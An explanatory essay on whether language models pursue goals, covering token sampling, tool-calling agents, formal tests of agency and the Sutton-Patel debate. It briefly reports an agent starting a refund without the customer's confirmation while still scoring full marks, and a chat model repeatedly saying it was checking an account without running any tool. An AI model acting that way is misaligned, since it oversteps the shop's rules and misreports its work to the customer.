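# Do language models pursue goals or only produce plausible text, and what would AI need to make consequential decisions?

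## How does producing a sentence differ from making a decision?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and companies now also connect these models to other software, so that a line of generated text can cancel an order, send an email or pay out money. Some researchers say that the model in such a system still only produces plausible text, and that the surrounding software carries out the actions. Others say that a system that keeps bringing about the same outcome is pursuing that outcome, whatever goes on inside it. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the model generates text and how that text leads to an action.

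### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word or a part of a word. Most English words take one token, but other languages often need more: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

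$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting called temperature. In an earlier draft of the book, Jurafsky and Martin apply this to the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of four words. At a temperature of 1, the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

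The software must then choose one token. Always taking the most probable one produces generic, repetitive text, so most systems draw a token at random according to its probability, and "all" comes up about 44% of the time. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it reaches 95%. At 10 it falls to 27%, barely above the other three. The software adds the drawn token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the network produces a special token that ends the response. Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same message, which matters more when it is deciding on a refund than when it is writing a poem.

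A base model is a network trained only to predict existing text. During training, it predicts each next token in an enormous body of writing, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the network to make the token that really came next more probable. The resulting model continues documents well but follows instructions badly. When an early GPT model was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was predicting how the text would continue if it came from "a random webpage".

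Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, then on comparisons between better and worse responses, and often on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the comparison step for InstructGPT, a post-trained version of the company's GPT-3. People ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their preferences. Its predictions served as the reward, the score that further training increased. The raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. When prompted about the moon landing, InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. It generated this by the same procedure as before, one token at a time, but post-training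 had changed the probabilities of the tokens.

### One refund, two systems

Suppose a customer asks to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 to an online shop. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on requests like this in a simulated shop with its own database and rulebook. Two quite different systems could handle the customer's request.

In one, the model reads the customer's message and the shop's rules, then drafts a reply saying that the bottle qualifies and that $54.04 will go back to the card. A clerk reads the draft, looks up the order and either starts the return or throws the draft away. The shop's records don't change until the clerk acts.

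In the other, the model also has a list of operations that the shop's software offers, each with a name and blanks to fill in. At some point the model writes a line like this:

`start_return(order="1047", item="water bottle", refund_to="card 6143")`

This is a tool call. The network generates it token by token, like any other text. A program around the model, called a harness, recognises the line as a command and runs it, which changes the order's status to "return requested". *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness then adds the result to the text and runs the model again. If the card number is not in the customer's profile, the shop's software returns "Error: payment not found", and the model has to continue from there, perhaps by asking the customer for another card. The cycle stops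 when the model writes a final answer without a tool call, or when it reaches a limit.

A model in such a loop is an agent in the engineering sense, which leaves open whether it has goals. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and distinguishes them from workflows, in which programmers set the steps in advance. A refund workflow might always look up the order, check the date and pay. A refund agent can look up the order, find something odd and ask a question instead of paying, because the model's output determines the next step.

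In his lecture *Agents, Environments, and Planning*, the computer scientist Victor Zhong explains the difference with a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. "The door is closed" describes the world, while "I hereby resign" changes it, and a tool call is like the resignation. A reader can mistake a sentence about an action for the action itself. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, includes a refund conversation in which a model named Muse Glimmer 30B had to write a bracketed marker on its own line to run any tool. In seven consecutive replies, the model wrote that it was looking up the account or validating the purchase, but it left out the marker each time, so no tool ran and the customer complained of getting nowhere. Across the test, 45.5% of the model's 1,452 customer-service conversations contained no tool call, while every such conversation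 with another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, contained at least one. A model that writes fluently about looking up an account may still fail to do it, and Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* treats tool use as a skill that developers have to train.

An action is an output that changes or fetches something, such as the tool call or a message that goes straight to the customer. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, as distinct from the shop's rulebook, which customer-service researchers also call a "policy". A language model's next-token probabilities already fit this definition, so Minneker (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Tool Use*, calls a model without tools "a text-only policy". With tools, the same model becomes a controller that picks which operation to run and with what arguments.

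Reward is the score that a training program or a test gives a system for what it did. In τ-bench, the reward is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and the replies contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. The phrasing of the replies doesn't otherwise affect the score, so an agent that apologises well but returns the wrong item gets 0. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that starts a return without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the shop's rules but may still score 1.

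A consequential decision is a choice among options that materially changes what happens to people or things outside the system. Paying the refund is a consequential decision, and so is refusing it, since refusal leaves the customer $54.04 worse off. *CXBench* (2026), a test built on regulated customer-service work, separates "draft" tools, which prepare an action for the customer to review, from "submit" tools, which carry it out and change the records. In the system with the clerk, the clerk makes the decision, at least as long as they read the drafts. If the clerk approves every draft unread, the model's text determines the outcome. An action can also be available to a system and still be wrong, as in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents in business software where an operation the agent is able to perform may break the company's rules.

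### Three questions that arguments run together

People who argue over whether an AI system "really decides" are often answering different questions. One is whether the system's output has effects, which depends mostly on what the model is connected to. The same line from the same model starts a customer's return if software is set up to act on it, and does nothing otherwise. Having effects doesn't show that a system has a purpose, since a coin toss connected to the shop's payment software would have effects too.

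Whether a system selects its outputs for their effects is a separate question. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary chess programs. One has learned from a database of grandmaster games and plays the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other has explored every possible game and plays the move with the best chance of winning. Both output one move at a time, and in many positions they would choose the same one. They differ in positions where grandmasters usually make a mistake, because the first program repeats it. A refund agent could resemble either program. It might write the tool call because conversations like this one usually contain such a call at this point, or because training rewarded the runs that ended with the database in the right state. An observer could not tell which from a routine return. A failed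 payment provides better evidence, since a system that selects for the outcome should look for another way to reach it. This evidence is still imperfect, because a model trained on enough transcripts of persistent clerks would do the same.

Even if the agent does steer towards a completed return, the goal may not be its own. The customer asked for the return and the shop wrote the instructions, so the agent may serve their goal as a courier serves the sender's, with no stake in the parcel. With a language model, the goal could also belong to a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that an assistant such as Claude is something like a character in a text that the model writes. They show a story, completed by a base model, in which David gives his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. It does not follow that the network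 wants the job. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to speak of a character's goals and possibly "fraught" to speak of the model's, and they leave open whether the model has any agency beyond the character.

A system can choose its outputs for their results without affecting anything outside it, or the other way around. McGoldrick's perfect chess program, playing against itself on a disconnected computer, selects every move for its result but changes nothing outside the computer. The coin wired to the payment software affects real payments, though it doesn't land on a side because of what will follow.

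### The two positions

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, holds that language models have no goals. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that they mimic people and do not work out what to do. When Patel suggested that their goal is next-token prediction, Sutton replied that a model's predictions do not influence the tokens that arrive, so the model is not trying to change anything in the world. He added that without a goal, there is no right thing to say. Salvaggio (2026), in *A Text That Signs Itself*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering language. He argues that a model produces the tokens that open an email program and send a message in the same way as any other tokens. A written prohibition in the prompt is also text for the model to continue, and the model may gradually reinterpret it as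 it writes. On this view, the harness, the software around the model, turns its text into actions, and human readers give the text a purpose. Jurafsky and Martin's technical account gives this view some support, since it describes an agent as still a token predictor, with actions added to the tokens it can produce.

Those who think language models do pursue goals point to outcomes. Patel argued to Sutton that a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad "does have the goal of getting math problems right". A system that reaches the right answer across many unfamiliar problems, and drops a failing approach to try another, behaves as a system with that goal would. McGoldrick argues from mechanism that "next-token predictor" describes only the form of the output, one token after another, and not what training put into the probabilities. Training a base model makes a token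 more probable because it appeared in existing text, whereas training on results makes it more probable because the sequence containing it earned a high reward. If an agent gets refunds right in thousands of different conversations, defenders of this position think that describing it as "only continuing text" adds no further fact about it.

Sutton conceded that in mathematics, models "can have a goal to find the proof", one that people have given them. He would not extend this to the physical world, where, in his view, a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience. The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest, because Sutton's point about prediction applies to base models, and Patel's example is a model that had further training on results. They disagree about how far such training extends beyond problems with checkable answers, and whether a goal set by someone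 else should count.

### From the chatbots of 2022 to the agents of 2026

When OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model in January 2022, it was trying to reduce false, toxic or irrelevant answers. A person read each answer and decided what to do about it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was already predicting to Axios that AI systems would come to "make more consequential decisions". By mid-2024 researchers were testing agents that changed records, with poor results. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline ones, and its chance of completing the same shop task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. In 2026 Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has a section on agents in its opening chapter, and that year's tests include agents that submit binding changes in regulated businesses.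 An agent can still misunderstand what its user meant, but it also keeps acting after the user has stopped typing. When a payment fails or a rule blocks an action, software can run the agent's next output without a person checking it first.

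## What would show that a system pursues a goal?

A refund agent that keeps trying until the customer's money goes through seems to have a goal. So does a thermostat, if keeping a room at 20°C counts as trying. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria for pursuing a goal, and these give different answers even for simple devices. Three cases show how they differ. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 20°C and off when it gets warmer. A chess engine searches through possible continuations of a game and plays the move it rates highest. A tenant asks a language model for a letter that will persuade her landlord to replace a broken boiler, and the model writes a page of polite argument.

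### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the best-known criterion, that a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps to predict its behaviour. We can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance. Nobody can follow all the positions that a chess engine evaluates, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives a pocket calculator as a contrasting case. Saying that it wants correct answers adds nothing, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

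The thermostat is harder to place. It maintains a temperature and restores it after someone opens a window. But "it wants the room at 20°C" predicts little more than "it switches on below 20°C", so one could say either that the thermostat has a minimal goal or that a goal is unnecessary to explain what it does. The computer scientist John McCarthy took the more generous view in 1979, writing that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs.

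The stance gives more than one answer for the letter. Dung thinks we best predict a large language model's behavior by assuming that its goal is accurate text prediction. But someone guessing what the letter will say would do better to assume that it is meant to persuade the landlord, since a persuasive letter would remind him of his legal duties and leave out last month's late rent. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) defends the second kind of description. One could also call the model a number cruncher, and anyone who finds "next-token predictor" more informative than that has similar reasons to look for a still more informative description. The argument doesn't settle whether the model is trying to persuade the landlord, to please the tenant, or to do neither.

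Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) put it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have asked what ChatGPT wants on this view. Much depends on whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them, the question Goldstein and Levinstein raise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but the data inconclusive.

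Goals are harder to identify in language models than in animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what most animals are after. There is no such list for language models, so we have to guess a model's goals and beliefs together. For example, a letter that leaves out the late rent could come from a system that aims to persuade and represents the rent as a weak point, or from one that has no information about the rent.

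### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that customers had become less sensitive to price. They argue against definitions based only on what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Someone who assumed the rock "wants to stop the water" would predict its behavior correctly every time, but the rock isn't trying to do anything. It doesn't meet their definition because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

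Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right, ends up where it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse whose goal is cheese will start choosing left. It would also choose left if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice usually carried the mouse the wrong way. A mouse that just liked turning right would keep choosing right in both cases. Kenton and colleagues built an algorithm that uses such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which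 are the goals that those decisions serve.

The thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning: the training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished network, whose settings no longer change, generally does not. A chess engine that searches would pass, because if its programmers added a rule that stalemate wins, it would search for stalemates. McGoldrick's imaginary program that copies grandmasters would fail, because it would keep playing as before.

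A language model's network is also fixed after training, but users can tell the model about a change in circumstances. Suppose the tenant adds that her landlord ignores appeals to sympathy and worries about fines. If the next draft drops the shivering grandmother and cites the housing code, the output has adapted to a change in what will persuade the landlord. This is some evidence that the model selects its words for their effect on him. But people who write to such landlords also cite the housing code, so a model that only produces plausible text could make the same switch. A better test would use a situation few writers have faced, such as a landlord who grants only requests with an even number of sentences.

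### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing uniformly among its options. A utility function $U$ represents the goal by giving each outcome a number. Since a clumsy mouse may still be after the cheese, the prediction has to allow for different levels of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

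$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}$$

This is the softmax formula again, with expected utility as the score and $\beta$ in place of $1/\tau$. At $\beta=0$ the formula predicts random behaviour, and at high values it predicts that the system almost always takes the best action. If there are $n$ options, the score of the system's actual policy $\pi$ is

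$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

The expectation averages over the system's behavior, and the maximum is taken over levels of competence to find the one that best fits that behavior. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting $\beta$ is $\log 2$, at which the formula also predicts 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2=-0.50$, against $\log\frac{1}{2}=-0.69$ for a uniform guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and perfect avoidance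 is as unlikely to happen by chance as perfect pursuit.

By this measure, a thermostat that never errs scores 0.69 for each decision to heat or not, the same as the perfect mouse. A chess engine that always finds the single best move among 30 legal ones scores $\log 30$, or about 3.4, although nobody could calculate the utilities exactly for a whole game. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over chance, and a choice among 30 moves can provide more evidence than a choice between two. They also tested an easier goal by enlarging the target in a small grid world, which had a cliff along one edge, from one square to as many as four. Agents that followed the best policy then scored lower for reaching the target, since many other policies would also have done well.

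The measure stops being useful for the letter if the utility function may depend on the text itself. Any system that always gives the same output to the same prompt can then get the top score, because some utility function rewards exactly that output. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model against its own text. The goal has to concern something beyond the text, such as whether the landlord replaces the boiler, and scoring the model then requires finding out how landlords respond to many other letters. The uniform guess is also a poor baseline, because a random string of tokens is so unpersuasive that even a weak letter would score above zero. A fairer experiment would fix most of the letter and have the model choose between two opening arguments whose effects on readers the researchers already knew.

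### Whose purpose is it?

A good chess engine does well on all of these criteria, though few people would say that it cares about winning. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Nicholas Shea (2026) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of purpose. Unlike rocks and glaciers, AI agents have purposes, but people impose them from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. Someone set the thermostat to 20°C, programmers gave the engine the goal of checkmate, and the goal of getting a new boiler came from the tenant. On this account, even a system that starts to pursue a goal its makers never intended lacks a purpose of its own.

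Shea's distinction rests on the argument that purposes in nature arise together with goal-directed behaviour, in a way that is missing from current AI. This is a reply to the objection that natural selection imposed hunger on animals much as programmers imposed winning on the engine. Shea does not think that only biology could produce such purposes, and sees "tiny hints" of AI systems moving in that direction. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people specify most AI goals from outside "for now", but they still count such systems as agents. There is a modest case for calling a robot vacuum cleaner an agent if it learns a map of the room and checks for dust.

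Shea also requires some unity of purpose. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025) gives the example of a buffet guest who wants both food and the respect of friends, and who may end up with neither by holding back one minute and gorging the next. The thermostat has only one goal, so it has nothing to reconcile, while the chess engine weighs material against the safety of its king on a single scale. The language model may write the tenant's letter in one conversation and the landlord's refusal in the next. A lawyer might do the same for two clients, but would be unified by a steady aim of serving whoever is paying. Whether a model has a comparably steady aim is an open question. Shea points out that interpreters like Dennett already assume coherence, since they can find a goal only where behaviour forms a pattern. Someone who identifies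 goals with representations inside a network has to add the requirement, because a network could represent several goals without having a stable way of trading them off.

Dung describes agency as a profile on five dimensions instead of looking for a single dividing line. The three cases compare roughly as follows on those dimensions.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess engine | Model writing the letter |
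|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking or maintaining a state across many situations | Minimal | Yes | Yes, at least towards accurate text |
| Autonomy: starting to act unprompted, and learning | Starts unprompted but learns nothing | Waits for a position | Waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy: affecting the world with no person in between | Heats the room | Moves pieces in a virtual game | None, as the tenant sends the letter |
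| Planning: a learned sensitivity to what will help later | None | Yes if it learned by playing, no if programmers wrote it in | Disputed |
| Intentionality: having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | None | None | Disputed |

The thermostat has more efficacy than the model that writes the tenant's letter. If the tenant connects the model to her email account, its efficacy rises, although nothing in the network has changed. For this reason, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, object to calling such a system an agent. They distinguish "agentic" systems, which get their competence from workflows that engineers have built around a model, from "agentive" systems, which have their goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning inside them. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar divide between a predictive core and the engineered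 software that runs it. Brains are organised to control a body, with prediction as a by-product, whereas in language models prediction comes first.

Suppose the tenant's agent negotiates with the landlord by email for a month, and a program pastes "get the boiler replaced" at the top of the agent's prompt every morning. If the agent drops the matter as soon as someone deletes that line, the program was sustaining the goal. But a forgetful person who relies on a to-do list can still pursue a goal. Similarly, the model and its software may together pursue an outcome that the model alone would not.

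### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because each measure shows only how well an observer's model fits the system. One difficulty is how specifically to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, protein or the end of hunger, and its behavior fits all of these goals. The goal behind the letter could equally be a new boiler, a new boiler by Friday or a satisfied tenant.

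Rajcic and Søgaard also look for cases where the formulas fail. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good, so even aimless wandering counts as perfect cheese-seeking. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score. In a harder case, two mice race for the same cheese. If one runs the wrong way, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. Persuasion raises the same problem, because the letter's effect depends on what the landlord thinks the tenant will do if he refuses.

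They think looking inside the system doesn't help, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers set by training. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because researchers usually look for a language model's goals in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing a particular input.

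Dung accepts that goals are visible only to someone who takes the intentional stance, but holds that the patterns themselves are objective. The chess engine takes the queen whether or not anybody is watching. Kenton and colleagues concede more, because what their method identifies as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves the boiler out of the model, the method labels the landlord's change of mind as the goal. Once the researcher has chosen the variables, however, experiments determine the answer, just as speed can be measured once a frame of reference is chosen.

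Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. Other problems they raise have partial remedies. For instance, Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a system can do, so that they don't mistake inability for lack of interest. The objection is strongest when several goals fit everything a system has done so far, because only a new situation can then distinguish between them. If the landlord offers a lower rent instead of a boiler, an agent whose goal is to get the boiler should refuse, while one whose goal is to satisfy the tenant should ask her.

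### What researchers can test now

Researchers can already run several of these tests on current models, at least in small worlds. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Since the whole map was visible, they could compare every step with the best available one. The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored a grid or swapped the start with the goal, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

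They then blocked the way with a locked door and put a key elsewhere on the grid. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key became useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This comes close to Kenton and colleagues' test, because removing the door changes what the key achieves, and the model's behaviour mostly changed with it. Even without the door, though, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the key. On another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, although a system pursuing only the goal square would have no reason to prefer that route. The model may have learned from its training text that keys in games are meant to be collected.

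Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. They could then check whether a wrong step was sensible given where the model represented the goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes going further by intervening on a system to find out whether some mechanism inside it stores a goal and keeps it stable.

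Researchers can run Dennett's and Kenton's tests on any model whose prompts and tools they control. MEG requires an environment small enough for researchers to try out other policies, so it suits a grid world better than a task like writing a letter. They can test for unity of purpose by checking whether a model makes the same trade-off between two goals across many conversations. They can test Xing and colleagues' distinction by removing parts of the surrounding software.

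Dung's fifth dimension, reflecting on one's reasons and endorsing them, is much harder to test. A model will readily write that it has considered its reasons and stands by them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that in a pure conversation, a model's statements are also its only actions. If two statements conflict, no other behaviour can show which one to believe. An agent with tools provides more evidence, because it can write one thing and do another. No behavioural test can establish whether a system has a purpose of its own in Shea's sense, because that depends on where the purpose came from, and a purpose of its own could lead to the same tool call as one that isn't.

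## Does learning to predict text give a model a goal?

Every chatbot and agent described so far began as a base model, which learned by predicting text that people had written. Predicting tokens is the obvious candidate for any goal this training gives a model. If the training gives it no goal, a refund agent's apparent goals must come from somewhere else, such as later training or the text itself.

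### What prediction training rewards

The training program scores predictions with a formula called cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability that the network gave it. Training adjusts the network to make $L$ smaller. In the earlier example, the network gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If "all" comes next, this prediction adds 0.82 to the sum, whereas a probability of 0.9 would have added only 0.11.

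Accurate probabilities give a lower average loss than overconfident guesses. Suppose that, in a company's archive, clerks answer a certain complaint with reply A 70% of the time and reply B 30%. If we treat each reply as a single token, a network that gives A a probability of $q$ has an average loss of $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$. The lowest possible value is 0.61, at $q=0.7$. A network that was 99% sure of A would have an average loss of 1.39, because its loss would be very high whenever B appeared. The loss does not depend on whether A or B satisfied the customer.

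During training, the network also makes each prediction from the real preceding text rather than from its own earlier predictions, a practice called teacher forcing. If the text is an old chat with an angry customer, for example, the customer's next message stays the same whatever reply the network predicts. Since a prediction cannot change what comes next, training gives the network no direct incentive to steer events.

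### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton argues in an interview with Patel that language models lack goals. He starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and says that something without goals is "just a behaving system". He doesn't consider next-token prediction a "substantive" goal because it "doesn't change the world".

Sutton concludes that nothing makes one of a language model's outputs right and another wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, and a learner can check its beliefs about what to do against that reward. A language model learns what a person did in a given situation, with the implicit suggestion that it should do the same, and cannot check this suggestion. He therefore also denies that imitation provides prior knowledge of how to act, since prior knowledge has to be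 an initial belief about some truth.

Sutton is right that a prediction cannot influence the training text, but that may not rule out accurate prediction as a goal. A weather forecaster cannot influence tomorrow's rain, but she can still aim to forecast it accurately because she controls the forecast. Sutton's word "substantive" excludes this kind of goal, and Patel agreed that next-token prediction is "not a goal about the external world". They almost entirely agree here about what prediction training does, but differ over what to call a goal.

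The argument is weaker for a chatbot in use than for a network in training. In training, the network observes tokens that arrive regardless of what it predicts. When a chatbot writes, the software adds each token the network produces to the text, so the token affects everything that follows, including the user's next message. Tokens in use are therefore actions, which fits Sutton's own remark to Patel that the next token is "what the actions should be". This corrects Sutton's description of a working chatbot, but acting in this sense doesn't show that the chatbot has a goal, because prediction training never taught the network to choose tokens for their effects.

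Sutton also said that a language model doesn't predict how a person will respond to it. Patel replied that you can ask the model what the user might say next. Sutton didn't count the answer as a prediction, because the model would not be surprised if the user said something else and would not change as a result. But a base model trained on conversation transcripts has to predict both speakers' lines, so it does learn how people tend to respond to particular remarks. It just makes no lasting adjustment when a live user responds unexpectedly. That affects how well a system can decide, but it doesn't necessarily rule out having a goal, since a person who could no longer form new memories might still be trying to get a refund.

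### Is prediction a short form of reinforcement learning?

Patel's most technical reply was that next-token prediction is already "very short-horizon RL". The model predicts a token, and training improves it by comparing the prediction with the real token. He repeated the point in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, describing each token as a separate episode with a reward for predicting it well.

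The mathematics supports him up to a point. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, rewrote the training update for prediction as an update from reinforcement learning. They imagined the network drawing a token $a$ from its own probabilities $\pi$ after the text so far, $s$, and then receiving the reward

$$r(s,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)} & \text{if } a \text{ is the token that really came next}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

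Reinforcement learning would then adjust the network by the average of $r(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$, where $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the network's weights that increases the quantity after it fastest. The network draws the real token, $x$, with probability $\pi(x\mid s)$, and the reward for it is $1/\pi(x\mid s)$. The probability and the reward cancel, leaving $\nabla\log\pi(x\mid s)$, the same update that cross-entropy loss produces.

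This reward is an odd thing to pursue, however, because a better predictor gets no more of it on average than a worse one. A network that gives the real token a probability of 0.1 gets a reward of 10 one time in ten, and a network that gives it 0.5 gets a reward of 2 half the time, so both average 1. The equivalence holds because training treats the reward as a fixed number when calculating each update. Wu and colleagues also note that the reward depends only on the current position, since the dataset has already fixed the right answer. A word therefore gets no extra reward for improving the rest of the conversation.

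Patel is therefore right that the two kinds of training use the same mechanism, but as Sutton says, prediction training never rewards a model for the consequences of its output. In his follow-up, Patel conceded that imitation teaches a model only what a human was likely to say, and that developers don't specifically train language models to predict how their actions will affect the world. He defended imitation as a starting point for further training on results, which he thinks turns a base model into "a coherent agent with goals". On that account, a model acquires goals after prediction training, so he and Sutton hold similar views of the base model.

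### A training objective is not automatically the system's aim

The criterion used to train a language model may not reveal the model's goals, because the training program applies that criterion from outside and the network doesn't have to represent it. Patel first proposed that a language model's goal is next-token prediction because training rewards it. Others reason that a system trained only to predict can have no goals. Both arguments assume that we can infer a system's goals from its training criterion.

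In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation, because the process that shaped a system differs from what the system does. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem is thinking about the maths, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to take a vow of celibacy. Alexander also describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents its position in the line along a spiral in six dimensions and compares it with the line's length by rotating the spiral. Training the network to predict text produced this mechanism for tracking lengths.

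Dung's suggestion that a language model's goal is accurate text prediction works only if it means matching what people would write, which is different from making the text easy to predict. A base model that generates text could make its own predictions nearly perfect by repeating one word forever, and it would have a good reason to do so if its goal were to make the text easy to predict. An exact predictor of human writing would not do this if the software draws tokens at a temperature of 1. It would give each token the probability that the token has in human writing, so its text would be about as varied as ours. Real models do sometimes get stuck in repetition, particularly when the software always takes the most probable token, but the method of choosing tokens explains this without any goal.

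Training a model only to predict text doesn't show that it has no goals, either. Cross-entropy loss favours whatever internal mechanism predicts well, and the people who wrote the training text were pursuing goals of their own. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a physics professor who thinks for a moment and then answers a student's new question. To predict the answer reliably, a model would have to do the physics about as well as the professor. Similarly, the best way to predict a chess player's next move may be to work out which moves would help the player win.

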